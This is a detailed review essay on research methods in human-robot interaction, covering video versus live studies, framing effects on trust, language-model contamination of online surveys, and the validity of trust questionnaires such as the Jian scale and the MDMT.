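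Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) note in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* that only four studies in the 2015 review compared a humanoid in the room with a video recording of one. In their own comparison, 120 people at an Austrian museum watched a conversation of about four and a half minutes between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid, either live, through a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on ordinary video. The medium affected how immediate the scene felt, but not how eerie or likeable people found Roboy, or how willing they said they were to buy such a robot.

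This result is weaker support for video studies than it seems. With 30 people per group, the comparison between the live scene and ordinary video had 80% power only for a d of about 0.74 or larger, so Mara and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference. The live group also didn't interact with Roboy themselves. They watched the actor do all the talking, which was already close to watching a video.

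Results can also depend on whether a video shows a real or a simulated robot. In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) found that simulated encounters with a moving robot, and videos of them, produced a higher workload than real encounters and videos of those. On this measure, watching a video of a real robot was closer to meeting it than interacting with a simulated one was.

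On this evidence, video studies are a fairly good guide to people's average opinions of how a robot looks and moves in person, but not to whether they comply with an odd request or how much distance they keep from the robot.

### Matching the video to a real encounter

Hauser and colleagues tried to make video more informative by planning a live study first. Under their Vid2Real method, researchers write out a real-world experiment, including its hypothesis, setting and procedure, even if they never run it. They then design videos that reproduce it as closely as possible. In the door study, they filmed from a pedestrian's point of view, at the entrance where the live test would happen, and asked viewers to imagine being the pedestrian. The online results help researchers decide which conditions are worth testing live, and with how many people.

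The robot either waited silently at the door, turned its head towards the person and then the door, asked the person to open the door, or combined the request with the head movement. Viewers rated the robot's social intelligence from 1 to 5. The other main outcome, which Hauser and colleagues call compliance, was how far viewers agreed, also from 1 to 5, that the person in the video had responded as they would have. Viewers did not open a door themselves. Average compliance ratings were 3.37 for the silent robot, 3.70 for the head movement, 4.28 for the request and 4.38 for both together.

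The researchers then sent 26 people past the real robot, which a hidden operator controlled. One of the 13 who met the silent robot opened the door, compared with 11 of the 13 who met the robot that used both cues.

Ratings of the videos correctly predicted which version of the robot would get more help, but not how little help the silent one would get. Its average rating of 3.37 was above the midpoint, so if the ratings measure compliance, viewers leaned towards helping. At the real door, 12 out of 13 people did not help it. Someone watching a video can guess that the door matters, but someone walking past may not realise that the robot needs anything. Some live participants also heard the request but missed the head movement. A camera pointed at the robot makes subtle gestures hard to miss, so online studies probably exaggerate their effect.

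The online and live results matched better for ratings of social intelligence. Using both cues instead of neither raised the ratings by 0.68 points online and 0.52 points live. However, the live participants were all between 18 and 28, and their result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Hauser and colleagues calculated that 22 people would give the live study 95% power, and they treat its significant result as confirmation. The calculation was too optimistic because each online viewer had rated all four robots, which removes much of the variation between people, while each live participant met only one. For separate groups, the online averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.93, which requires about 62 people for 95% power. With 26 participants, the power was a little over 60%. Other teams that plan live studies this way risk recruiting too few people.

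Hauser and colleagues expect videos to be less informative about long interactions, as Woods and colleagues did in 2006. Woods and colleagues cite experiments in which babies interacted happily with their mothers over live video but became very distressed watching a recording, because the mother no longer responded to them. A video of a quiz with a humanoid has the same problem, since viewers can't ask their own questions and see how the robot responds.

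### Answers written by language models

A researcher who never meets the participants can't be sure that they wrote their own answers. Panel members earn money by completing questionnaires, so they have a reason to let a language model do it. The usual defence is an attention check, such as an item that tells people to select "strongly disagree". This catches people who click without reading, but a language model can follow the instruction and can also write plausible answers to open questions. Hauser and colleagues excluded 35 people, 8% of their sample, but that figure covers only the bad answers they detected.

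How much answers from language models distort a result depends on how the models respond. Suppose a friendlier voice raises people's trust in a robot by 0.3 points, and language models supply a tenth of the answers. If the models have no access to the voice and give both versions the same rating, the measured effect falls slightly, to 0.27 points. If they are given a written description of the voice and their ratings increase three times as much as people's, the measured effect rises slightly, to 0.36 points.

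Answers generated by language models may exaggerate a study's effects. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which language models that stood in for participants produced more extreme effects than people did. Written scenarios are probably more vulnerable than videos, because a model needs only the text. Researchers can ask about details that appear only in the video, but this will not stop someone who watches it and then has a model write the answers. A better check is to repeat part of the study in person. The live door study was small, with 26 pedestrians, but language models could not have taken their place.

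### Language models in place of human raters

Some researchers replace participants with language models, which can fill in thousands of questionnaires cheaply. According to Lockwood and colleagues, language models can approximate the answers of human groups if researchers give them suitable background information, but they do poorly at predicting individuals. When Wachowiak and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge scenarios involving robots, the models' answers had a correlation of up to 0.83 with people's, but their judgments were too positive and they handled videos poorly.

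Lockwood and colleagues tested whether a model can rate a conversation from the robot's point of view. They gave five models transcripts of conversations between a robot and 25 older adults, then had the models complete a reworded version of the participants' questionnaire. "I enjoyed talking with the robot" became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me".

Correlations between the models' and participants' ratings of enjoyment ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger. Seven participants found it both enjoyable and strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people seldom say they feel uneasy and instead ask curious questions about the robot, which the models treat as engagement.

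The finding about comfort comes from a single item about strangeness, whose scale the researchers had to reverse. An error in the reversal would also produce a negative correlation, so another team should repeat the test with a longer scale. However, a small live trial with four laboratory members suggests that the problem is real. Two of them talked with a robot about consciousness and rated the conversation's strangeness 5 out of 5, while the robot's language model rated it 1.

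The study reports 1,522 evaluations, but these are repeated ratings of the same 25 conversations. The models gave very similar answers each time, which shows they are consistent but not that they are right. With 25 people, even the best correlation, 0.72, could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.87, and asking the models again would not narrow that range. A much simpler program that scores the sentiment of words reached 0.67 on enjoyment. The models may therefore be useful for flagging dull conversations, but they can't replace asking people whether a robot made them uneasy.

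### What an online study is good evidence for

An online study can show which of two robots makes a better first impression on people like its participants, if the difference between the robots is as easy to notice in person as on a screen. For example, a company could learn whether its delivery robot seems more socially competent when it makes a spoken request than when it stays silent.

Researchers can also use online studies to identify live experiments that would need too many participants to be practical. In the door study, the request and the head movement produced almost the same ratings of social intelligence. Hauser and colleagues estimated that a live study would need 6,902 people to detect the difference, and the true number is probably higher because they made the same optimistic assumption as before. The company would do better to choose between the two on other grounds, such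 as whether people can hear the robot in a busy street.

Online and video studies give much weaker evidence about how many people will help a robot, obey it or keep a safe distance from it. If 80% of viewers say they would open a door for the robot, the company still needs to test it at a real door and count how many people do.

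## Experiments that change what people are told about the robot

A company that tests its delivery robot at a real door still has to decide what to tell people about it first. The company could call the robot a finished product or a prototype, give it a name, or mention that an employee can take over by remote control. In a framing experiment, researchers give randomly assigned groups different descriptions of a robot that behaves the same way for everyone.

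Some experimenters describe the robot's ability, calling it "advanced" or a "prototype". Others describe its nature, presenting it as a machine or a companion, often with a name and a story. They can also tell participants whether the robot controls itself or a person operates it. One sentence may convey several of these things. For example, "This is Paul, your new colleague" describes the robot's nature and also implies ability, because people expect a colleague to be good at the job.

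### Framing that nobody planned

Researchers influence how participants see the robot even in studies that aren't about framing. Suppose a recruitment advert invites people to "meet the future of care", the consent form warns that the robot's arm may stop abruptly, and the research assistant says "he's a bit shy today". Before the robot has moved, participants have been told that it is impressive, that it may fail and that it has moods.

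Adverts can also change who takes part. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) cites a study in which fewer people joined a survey when the invitation presented it as a contribution to research than when it offered a comparison with others. Who introduces the robot may also affect how much participants trust it. Kopp's (2022) dissertation on robots in factories, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, concludes from preliminary studies that trust in a robot at work also depends on trust in the people and institutions that develop, program and introduce it.

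Many participants have already read about robots in the press. To test the effect of such coverage, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle gave 1,151 German adults one of six mock newspaper articles about cobots, robots that share a workspace with factory workers. The articles were positive or negative and dealt with safety, job security or workers' autonomy. Readers judged the positive and negative articles very differently, but their opinions of cobots differed much less. The average rating of cobots' overall value was 60.0% after a positive article and 56.8% after a negative one (d of about 0.16). Detecting a difference that small with 80% power requires more than 600 people per group, so few laboratory studies are large enough to detect it reliably.

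Even this small effect may not come from tone alone. One article reported that serious injuries would fall by 30% and its counterpart that they would rise by 30%, so a reader who believed either had a good reason to change their opinion. Brauner and colleagues also measured opinions right after participants read a single article. Years of films and headlines could have a larger effect, but researchers can't randomly assign people to those.

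Researchers also cannot avoid framing by not introducing the robot. *Warning: This Robot is Not What it Seems!* uses the term expectation discrepancy for the gap between what people infer from a robot and what it can do. For example, someone who meets a humanoid may assume it can hold a conversation, even though nobody has said so.

### Assimilation and disappointment

A strong claim about a robot can raise or lower trust in it. In assimilation, people see what they were led to expect, so a student who has heard that a robot is advanced may interpret its long pause as careful thought. A strong claim can also lead to disappointment, where a fault reduces trust more because the person expected better.

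A hypothetical experiment illustrates how a robot's introduction and its reliability can together affect trust. Researchers tell one group that the robot is "the most capable assistant on the market" and the other that it is "an early version that still makes mistakes." Half of each group then interacts with a reliable robot and half with a faulty one. Afterwards, everyone rates their trust from 1 to 7.

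| Introduction | Reliable robot | Faulty robot | Cost of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Modest claim | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The strong introduction raises trust in the reliable robot by 0.6 points (assimilation) and lowers trust in the faulty one by 0.6 points (disappointment). A team that used only the strong introduction would therefore report that faults reduce trust by 2.2 points, while a team that used only the modest one would report a reduction of 1.0. Both results would be correct for the introduction used, but someone who read only one of the papers couldn't tell how much the introduction mattered.

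The two effects can also cancel each other out. Averaged over both robots, trust is 4.5 after either introduction. If a team compared the introductions without separating people who encountered a fault from those who didn't, it would conclude that framing has no effect.

The results are evidence of disappointment only if the group that heard the strong claim ends up trusting the faulty robot less than the other group does, as in the table. A larger drop in trust isn't enough, because that group started higher. If the faulty robot scored 3.4 after both introductions, trust would fall by 2.2 points after the strong claim and 1.6 after the modest one, even though the description no longer affected trust once people saw the fault.

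Testing this takes a fairly large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a study needs about 128 people to detect the difference between the two effects (2.2 and 1.0 points) with 80% power. It needs about 256 to detect the reversal, using a separate test of the 0.6-point difference for each robot.

### Claims about ability

*Judging a bot by its cover* (Paepcke and Takayama, 2010), the best-known experiment on claims about what a robot can do, raised or lowered 24 participants' expectations of one of two robotic pets, the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. The descriptions changed what people initially believed the robots could do. People who heard the modest description were less disappointed and had more positive opinions of the robot. Confirmation bias, in which people notice whatever fits their beliefs, and the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which they act so as to make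 those beliefs come true, would both predict better ratings from people with high expectations.

Both mechanisms therefore seem to have affected the same people at different times. The description first shaped their beliefs about the robot, and the robot then fell short of the stronger description. A questionnaire given before people met the robot would have favoured the stronger description. However, with 12 people per description, only an effect larger than about d = 0.85 could be significant, so Paepcke and Takayama probably overestimated the effect.

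Trust matters more when a robot's mistake spoils the work, and neither robotic pet had a job to do. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues (2020) had 35 people hang a banner with an autonomous mobile robot after hearing either a favorable or an unfavorable account of how well it worked. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette*, the researchers had programmed the robot to make mistakes such as dropping its end of the banner, and warned some participants that it might malfunction.

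After working with the robot, people with low expectations rated it as more reliable and trusted it more than they had before. Those with high expectations rated it as less reliable, but their trust did not change. The low-expectation group also regained more trust after the first error.

These results only partly support disappointment as an explanation. If broken promises reduced trust further, trust should have fallen in the high-expectation group, and it didn't. Perceived reliability changed in opposite directions in the two groups, but this could also mean that they started at different points and moved towards the same opinion of what they had seen. A warning that a robot may malfunction lowers expectations, but it also gives people an explanation when the banner falls, which might help trust recover even if they had expected the robot to do well. To separate these two effects, Washburn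 and colleagues could add a group that hears a strong claim together with the same warning.

The finding supports introducing robots honestly. Participants who were told the robot might malfunction received the more accurate description, and their trust in it was no lower at the end of the session than at the start.

### Names, stories and friends

Claims about a robot's nature can affect what people are willing to do to it. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015), Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet, and timed how long they hesitated. Some people first read that the robot's name was Frank, that he liked to play and that his favourite colour was red. Others read a story that didn't name the robot but described it as an object that had been around the laboratory for months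 and had recently got out of the building. The rest read nothing. Within each group, some people saw the robot moving and others lying still.

People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average after the story about Frank, 6.1 seconds after the other story and 3.5 seconds without a story, so a story evidently didn't need a name to increase hesitation. Both increases were only just significant in one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the usual two-sided test.

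A follow-up analysis found a clearer difference among people who saw the robot lying still. They hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without one. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who had read a story would hesitate longer than a randomly chosen person who had not about 73% of the time. When the robot moved, the averages were 5.1 seconds with a story and 4.4 without one, and the corresponding figure would be close to 50%.

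Darling and colleagues suggest that people may have been disappointed because the stories led them to expect more than the toy's simple movements delivered. A motionless robot would not cause that disappointment. They also mention that some participants disliked insects, which could have made them more willing to hit the robot when it moved. They had not predicted this pattern, so the experiment needs to be repeated. Hesitating to hit a robot is also different from trusting it, although the hesitation did seem to involve sympathy. People who scored high on a scale of compassion for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest.

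In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) tested whether children respond more strongly to a robot introduced as a friend. They studied 22 children aged three to seven with Tega, a fluffy talking robot. An adult presented Tega to one group as a "new friend" and spoke of "you two", while with the other group she called it "the robot" and "it". The children then looked at odd pictures with Tega, such as a giraffe in a dining room, and played a sorting game with it.

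The introduction made no significant difference to the children's answers about the robot, how much they talked, smiled or laughed, whether they said goodbye, or whether they thought an adult should let the robot finish its turn. Two measures of gaze did differ. During the picture task, children who had heard the machine introduction looked at Tega 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. During one turn of the game, children who had heard the "new friend" introduction looked at it more, 49% compared with 20%.

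Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that children may have looked at the machine more during the pictures because it seemed more novel. The two differences could also be due to chance, since they point in opposite directions and a few of so many measures would be significant even if the introduction had no effect. Parents' comments favoured the friendly introduction more clearly. In that group, 55% of parents remarked without prompting that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and none in the other group did.

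Tega's own behaviour may have limited how much the introduction could change children's views. The robot giggled and asked about their favourite colour, so one adult calling it "it" was weak evidence that it was only a machine. Whichever introduction they had heard, all the children who answered said that Tega could be happy, and 94% said that it could be their friend.

Adults working with a robot sometimes respond badly to human-like descriptions of it. In two studies reported in *Anthropomorphizing Robots* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2019), people read either a human-like or a functional description of NAO, a small humanoid robot, before doing a task with it. Afterwards they could donate money to save it from malfunctioning. In the first study, the human-like description made people less willing to donate. In the second, the researchers also explained how useful the robot was for the task, and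 the difference disappeared.

The most likely explanation is that the functional description told people what the robot was good for, and they paid to keep something useful. The human-like description didn't make people rate NAO as more human-like in either study, so it's hard to argue that human-likeness put donors off. Researchers who want to compare "friend" with "machine" should therefore give both groups the same facts about what the robot can do.

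### Why effects fade when people meet the robot

Descriptions tend to have clearer effects when people have little other information about the robot. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, showed 77 online participants a picture of NAO with one of two texts. Both gave the same facts, but one was written to suggest that the robot had more of a mind. Readers of that text rated its mental abilities at 2.79 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.14 for the other group (d = 0.76). In a second online experiment, videos of NAO behaving socially also raised these ratings. Neither effect appeared when the researchers combined both changes in a live experiment where people solved a puzzle with the robot.

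Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively conclude that perceptions of a robot's mind are harder to influence in person, where people see far more than the one feature the researcher varied. The online result may also overstate how much people believed. Participants had a picture, a description and a questionnaire on a single page, so they had little besides the description to base their answers on. The researchers also excluded 33 of the original 110 people for failing attention checks, one of which asked about a detail in the description. Those who remained had read it carefully, which passers-by in a shop may not do.

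Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, showed factory workers descriptions of a collaborative robot online. A human-like description raised trust only when workers saw their relation to the robot as cooperative, and not when they saw it as a competitor for their jobs.

In a later laboratory experiment with students and a real cobot, Kopp found no significant effect of the description, while working with the robot raised trust considerably. Meeting the robot may have cancelled the effect of framing, but the change from workers to students could also explain the result. The students had different attitudes to robots and different knowledge of them, and less reason to fear that a cobot would take their jobs. An experiment that gave workers and students the same descriptions, both online and in person, could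 separate the two explanations.

In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people solved puzzles by following directions from an industrial robot arm. Some had read that the robot was a colleague named Paul, and others that it was a tool named PR-5. Average trust fell from about 85 out of 100 to 64 after the robot gave a wrong direction. The description did not significantly affect trust at any stage, although those who read about Paul rated the robot as more transparent.

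Participants introduced to the robot as Paul did not rate it as significantly more human-like than those introduced to it as PR-5, so we may not learn much from the experiment about what happens when people do think of a robot as a colleague. The sample was also smaller than Roesler had planned. With about 25 people per description, the experiment had 80% power only for a d of about 0.8, which is larger than the effect in the online experiment with NAO. Together, the live studies give reason to doubt that framing has large effects in person, but they can't rule out moderate ones. Naming a robot Paul also differs from promising that it won't fail, and the experiments on claims about ability did find effects after people had met the robot.

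### Who is in control

People's beliefs about how a robot is controlled can influence responses they don't deliberately choose. Kory Westlund and colleagues describe an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues, who presented a humanoid robot either as an active, intelligent agent or as a device that only followed commands. Participants then worked alongside it on a version of the Simon task, the key-pressing task that three laboratories later used in their joint replication. They responded faster when the robot had been described as intelligent. Few people could adjust their reaction times by a few milliseconds to please an experimenter, so this is better evidence of a real change in perception than a higher rating would be.

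Experiments with virtual agents offer a comparison, because a character on a screen can look the same whether a person or a computer controls it. Wallkötter and colleagues cite several in which people attributed more of a mind to the agent when they believed a person was controlling it than when they believed a computer was.

Participants in most Wizard of Oz studies hold a false belief of this kind. A hidden operator listened to the children and chose Tega's recorded phrases, mainly because the robot couldn't understand their speech well enough. When 74% of the children said that Tega could think, they were partly describing the operator. This doesn't invalidate a comparison between two introductions, since the operator was there in both groups.

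A hidden operator can also affect later studies. Suppose a company shows its humanoid at a trade fair, where it pours drinks and jokes with visitors while an employee in the next room controls its speech and hands. The company never says the robot is autonomous but lets visitors assume it is. A month later, one of them takes part in a test of the autonomous version, which understands half of what he says. The demonstration had the same effect as a strong claim about the robot's ability, so his low rating may reflect the demonstration as much as the robot. The researchers would know this only if they asked what he had already seen of the robot.

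Researchers can at least correct false impressions when a session ends. After their video experiment, Wallkötter and colleagues told participants that the robot's apparent agency might differ from its true capabilities and directed them to the manufacturer's website. A similar notice at the trade fair would cost the company little, though it might make the demonstration less impressive.

### Scripts, belief checks and a second introduction

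Publishing the introduction word for word lets readers see details that a summary such as "a personified description" would leave out. Darling and colleagues print both of their stories and the instructions that followed. The people who had read about Frank were asked to strike "Frank", while everyone else was asked to strike "the object". The longer hesitation could therefore come from the story, from hearing the name at the last moment, or from both.

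It also helps if the person running the session doesn't know which introduction a participant has heard. In the study with Tega, the experimenter who would operate the robot left the area while another experimenter introduced it, so she couldn't unconsciously make Tega friendlier towards the children who had heard it introduced as a "new friend".

Researchers also need to check what participants believed about the robot. Without such a check, Roesler could have reported that thinking of a robot as a colleague doesn't affect trust, when participants may never have thought of it that way. To check beliefs about the robot's ability and who controls it, researchers could ask how often participants expected it to be right and whether they thought anyone was operating it. These questions should usually come after the trust ratings, because asking whether someone is operating the robot can make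 participants suspect that someone is.

Excluding everyone who fails the check can introduce a new bias. Suppose that sceptical people don't believe the strong claim, while nearly everyone believes the modest one. The exclusion then removes sceptics mainly from the group told the strong claim, and that group's average trust rises even if the claim had no effect. Researchers should report the result for all participants first and treat the analysis of believers as a supplement.

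The most informative remedy is to use two introductions in the same study, as in the invented experiment. If a new gripper raises trust by about the same amount after a strong claim and after a modest one, the result probably doesn't depend on how the robot was introduced. A team that can use only one introduction should choose the one future users will get, such as the text on the box or the speech a care-home manager gives when the robot arrives.

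## Questionnaires on trust and acceptance

Most experiments on framing measure trust with a questionnaire, so their results depend on what the answers mean. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology, in addition to many single questions. Kohn and colleagues (2021) write that a few popular scales dominate and that novice researchers tend to write their own questions without validating them first.

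### How two trust scales work

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. They started with words that people associate with trust in machines, grouped them statistically into a trust cluster and a distrust cluster, and derived 12 statements from these clusters. The HRI Scale Database, in which researchers rate the field's questionnaires, lists all 12. The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

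To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12. Suppose a student who has just done the quiz with the humanoid answers 2, 1, 3, 4 and 1 to the distrust items, which become 6, 7, 5, 4 and 7. She answers 5, 4, 4, 6, 6, 5 and 2 to the rest, with the 2 going to the last item, "I am familiar with the system". Her total is 61, so her score is 5.1. If she answers 6 to the familiarity item after a month with the robot and changes nothing else, her score rises to 5.4, although she trusts the robot no more than before.

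In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe a questionnaire that separates several kinds of trust. They first asked people to place 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it will not put them at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 words into two to six groups of their own and named the groups. About three quarters used at least four groups, and the names supported a fifth dimension, benevolence.

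The current MDMT has five dimensions with four items each. The reliable and competent dimensions measure performance trust, and the ethical, transparent and benevolent dimensions measure moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the scale with NAO, lists the benevolent items as benevolent, kind, considerate and "has goodwill".

People can choose "Does Not Fit" instead of rating an item, an option needed for many robots. When the scenario was a fire evacuation with a non-humanoid robot, some people marked statements such as "This robot is principled" as not applicable to that robot, or to robots in general. People gave these answers at different rates when the scenario was a game with a humanoid, even for statements that people had called inapplicable to all robots. What people thought applied to "robots in general" evidently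 depended on the robot they had in mind.

Overall trust scores worked well in that research despite the inapplicable items, but they can still be misleading. Suppose a man rates a care robot 6 on the eight performance items and 3 on the 12 moral ones, an average of 4.2. He rates a factory arm 5 on performance and chooses "Does Not Fit" for every moral item. If researchers average only the items he answered, the arm scores 5.0 and appears more trusted, although he rated its performance lower. They can avoid this by reporting performance and moral trust separately.

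### Consistent answers and the right construct

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent answers, and it has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the items agree. If k items have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). By convention, an alpha of at least 0.7 is acceptable.

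The Jian scale had an alpha of 0.94 in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. With 12 items, that implies an average correlation between items of about 0.57. By the same formula, three such items would have a reliability of about 0.80 and a single item only 0.57, which is why a one-question measure is noisy. But alpha also rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of 0.25 reach 0.87, so a high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure one thing.

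Close agreement among the answers to a trust questionnaire is weak evidence that it measures trust. If all 12 items captured how much people like a robot, the answers would still agree closely. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested validity in two studies, in which 540 people read descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car. The descriptions varied in whether the system performed well or acted with integrity. The better systems received higher trust scores, with effect sizes (d) from 1.5 to about 2.5.

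These very large effects show that the scale responds to what it should. They don't rule out the liking explanation, because people presumably also like a system that works and treats them fairly. Readers of a short text also have little else to base their answers on, as with the online descriptions of NAO.

The MDMT has a related problem. Malle and Ullman report alphas from the .70s to the .90s, but correlations between the five subscales are often above .50, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. People may distinguish five kinds of trust when they sort words but not when they judge a particular robot. In Ullman's doctoral research, however, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others, so the subscales can respond differently to the same information.

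*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that this kind of validation relied on sentences describing a robot's behaviour, and that the scale may not work as well in real interactions. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) provides some relevant evidence from a small live experiment, in which people filled in the MDMT after each of five stages with a small humanoid. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not (p = 0.07).

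The result looks like two separate kinds of trust, but a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust stayed the same. The researchers would have to test whether one kind of trust fell more than the other. They had usable data from only 14 of their 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot.

The HRI Scale Database rates scales by how many of 13 development and validation steps their papers report. The Jian scale scores 46%. The database's reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published statements, without explaining the change or making clear whether they ever tested the statements. The first version of the MDMT scores 62% and the second only 23%. The lower score doesn't mean that the second version is worse, because the reviewers rated the short paper in which Malle and Ullman summarise their work, and a summary leaves out many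 of the details that earn points.

### How researchers use the scales

A well-built scale can still produce poor evidence if researchers shorten it or analyse it badly. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) covers 110 papers from the field's main conference between 2016 and 2019 that used Likert scales, sets of statements that people agree or disagree with. Researchers both designed the scale and tested the results properly in only three of the papers. In 18% of the papers, they measured a complex attitude with fewer than four statements.

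The figure of three in 110 makes the problem look worse than it is. More than half of the papers were marked down for not checking or reporting the assumptions behind a statistical test, which often makes little difference to the result. Schrum and colleagues say they do not refute any paper's conclusions and admit to similar faults in their own earlier work. In about 11% of the papers, researchers made the more serious error of testing several items separately without allowing for the higher chance of a false positive. When Schrum and colleagues applied a standard correction, about 40% of the results in those papers were no longer significant.

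Some researchers recommend at least four items for an attitude as complex as trust. Malle and Ullman accept single questions more readily, if they name the task. "Do you trust this robot to carry a full cup of tea to your chair?" is clear enough to stand alone, whereas "Do you trust this robot?" leaves each person to imagine a different task. Even a precise single question gives noisy answers, so the tea question needs more participants than a longer scale would.

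More recent reviews suggest that the choice of measure remains haphazard. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in Human–Robot Interaction (HRI)* (Firmino de Souza et al., 2025) reviewed 34 articles from 2014 to 2024. Ten (29.4%) did not define trust, and about as many used their own definition. Seven (20.6%) used validated instruments, nine (26.5%) used custom questions, and eight (23.5%) combined several measures.

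Validated instruments are slightly more common than the 20.6% suggests, because seven of the 34 articles were reviews, which had no participants to question. Among the other 27, the share is still only 26%. Without a definition of trust, a reader can't judge whether the questions fit what the researchers meant by it, and two articles that report "higher trust" may be about different things.

Changing an established scale creates a similar problem. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which deals with the Jian scale, warns that researchers can easily undo a scale's validation by changing its parts. For example, a team would have good reason to drop the item about familiarity, but its scores would then not be comparable with those from the full scale. The team could report scores for both versions.

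### Agreement, politeness and positive bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question and 60% agreed with its negative version. If the same people answered both, at least 20% of them agreed with both.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements reduces this bias. If a habit of agreeing adds one point to every answer, the average on the Jian scale rises by only 0.17 points, because five of its twelve items are reverse-scored. The average on the MDMT rises by a full point, because it has no unfavourable items. However, people find reversed items confusing, and a negative statement may not be the exact opposite of a positive one. For example, someone can doubt that a robot is reliable without thinking it deceptive. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*,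 the trust and distrust items mostly formed two separate factors. This could mean that distrust is more than a lack of trust, or only that people answer negative statements differently.

Politeness is harder to cancel out, because a participant who wants to be nice about the robot agrees that it is dependable and denies that it is deceptive. If politeness shifts each answer by one point, the Jian score rises by a full point, despite the mix of positive and negative items. People may be polite to the robot itself, particularly if it asks the questions, or to the engineer who built it standing nearby. The replication by Leichtmann and Nitsch was too small to rule out a modest effect of this kind with a humanoid.

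Some trust scales include items about a robot's makers. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), in the HRI Scale Database, lists Körber's 19-item scale, which includes "The developers are trustworthy". This item makes sense when someone is deciding whether to buy a robot, since the robot's purpose depends on the people who made it, but in a laboratory it encourages participants to judge their hosts. If a friendly engineer raises participants' answers to two such items by two points each, the average of all 19 rises by about 0.2 points, even if their opinion of the robot stays the same.

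People may also give socially desirable answers to make themselves look good, which can distort trust ratings in either direction. A factory worker may hide his doubts so his manager doesn't think he's backward, while an engineering student may exaggerate hers to avoid seeming gullible. Having someone with no connection to the robot collect the answers anonymously should reduce both this bias and politeness.

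Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the Jian scale itself skews people's answers towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint of 4 is therefore poor evidence that people trust a robot. A comparison between two robots is less affected, because the bias should raise both scores. But if scores cluster near the top of the scale, the more trusted robot has little room to score higher, and the measured difference will be too small.

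### Scores collected only after the interaction

Researchers usually give the Jian scale at the end of a task, because stopping to answer 12 questions interrupts the interaction and may change it. If participants average 5.6 at the end, they may have started at 5.0 and gained trust, or started at 6.2 and lost some. Researchers therefore need an earlier score to claim that meeting the robot increased trust, but not to compare two robots in a randomised study, since the groups should start at about the same level.

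Some researchers wait until after a session to ask participants how they felt before it. The questionnaire in *Hello Stretch Robot 3* (2026), written for a pilot study in which a mobile robot hands people a tennis ball, does this for trust, physical safety and privacy. People who enjoyed the session may remember being more nervous beforehand than they were, because that makes a better story of improvement. Participants can also see the "before" and "after" questions together and guess that the researchers expect a difference.

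Asking before the session avoids these memory errors, but it alerts participants to the topic, and many have no real opinion of a robot they haven't met. Schrum and colleagues suggest offering a neutral answer at that stage. Researchers can use shorter scales to track trust during the session. Malle and Ullman report good results with ten items, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* presents a three-item version of the Jian scale.

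### Do weak correlations with behaviour discredit questionnaires?

A common objection is that trust questionnaires fail because their scores correlate only weakly with what people do. A weak correlation can also arise because the test of behaviour is unreliable. The attenuation formula gives the size of this effect:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and following a robot's advice is 0.6, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the behavioural test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.38. This drop comes from measurement error, mostly in the behavioural test rather than the questionnaire, and is not evidence against the theory that trust affects reliance.

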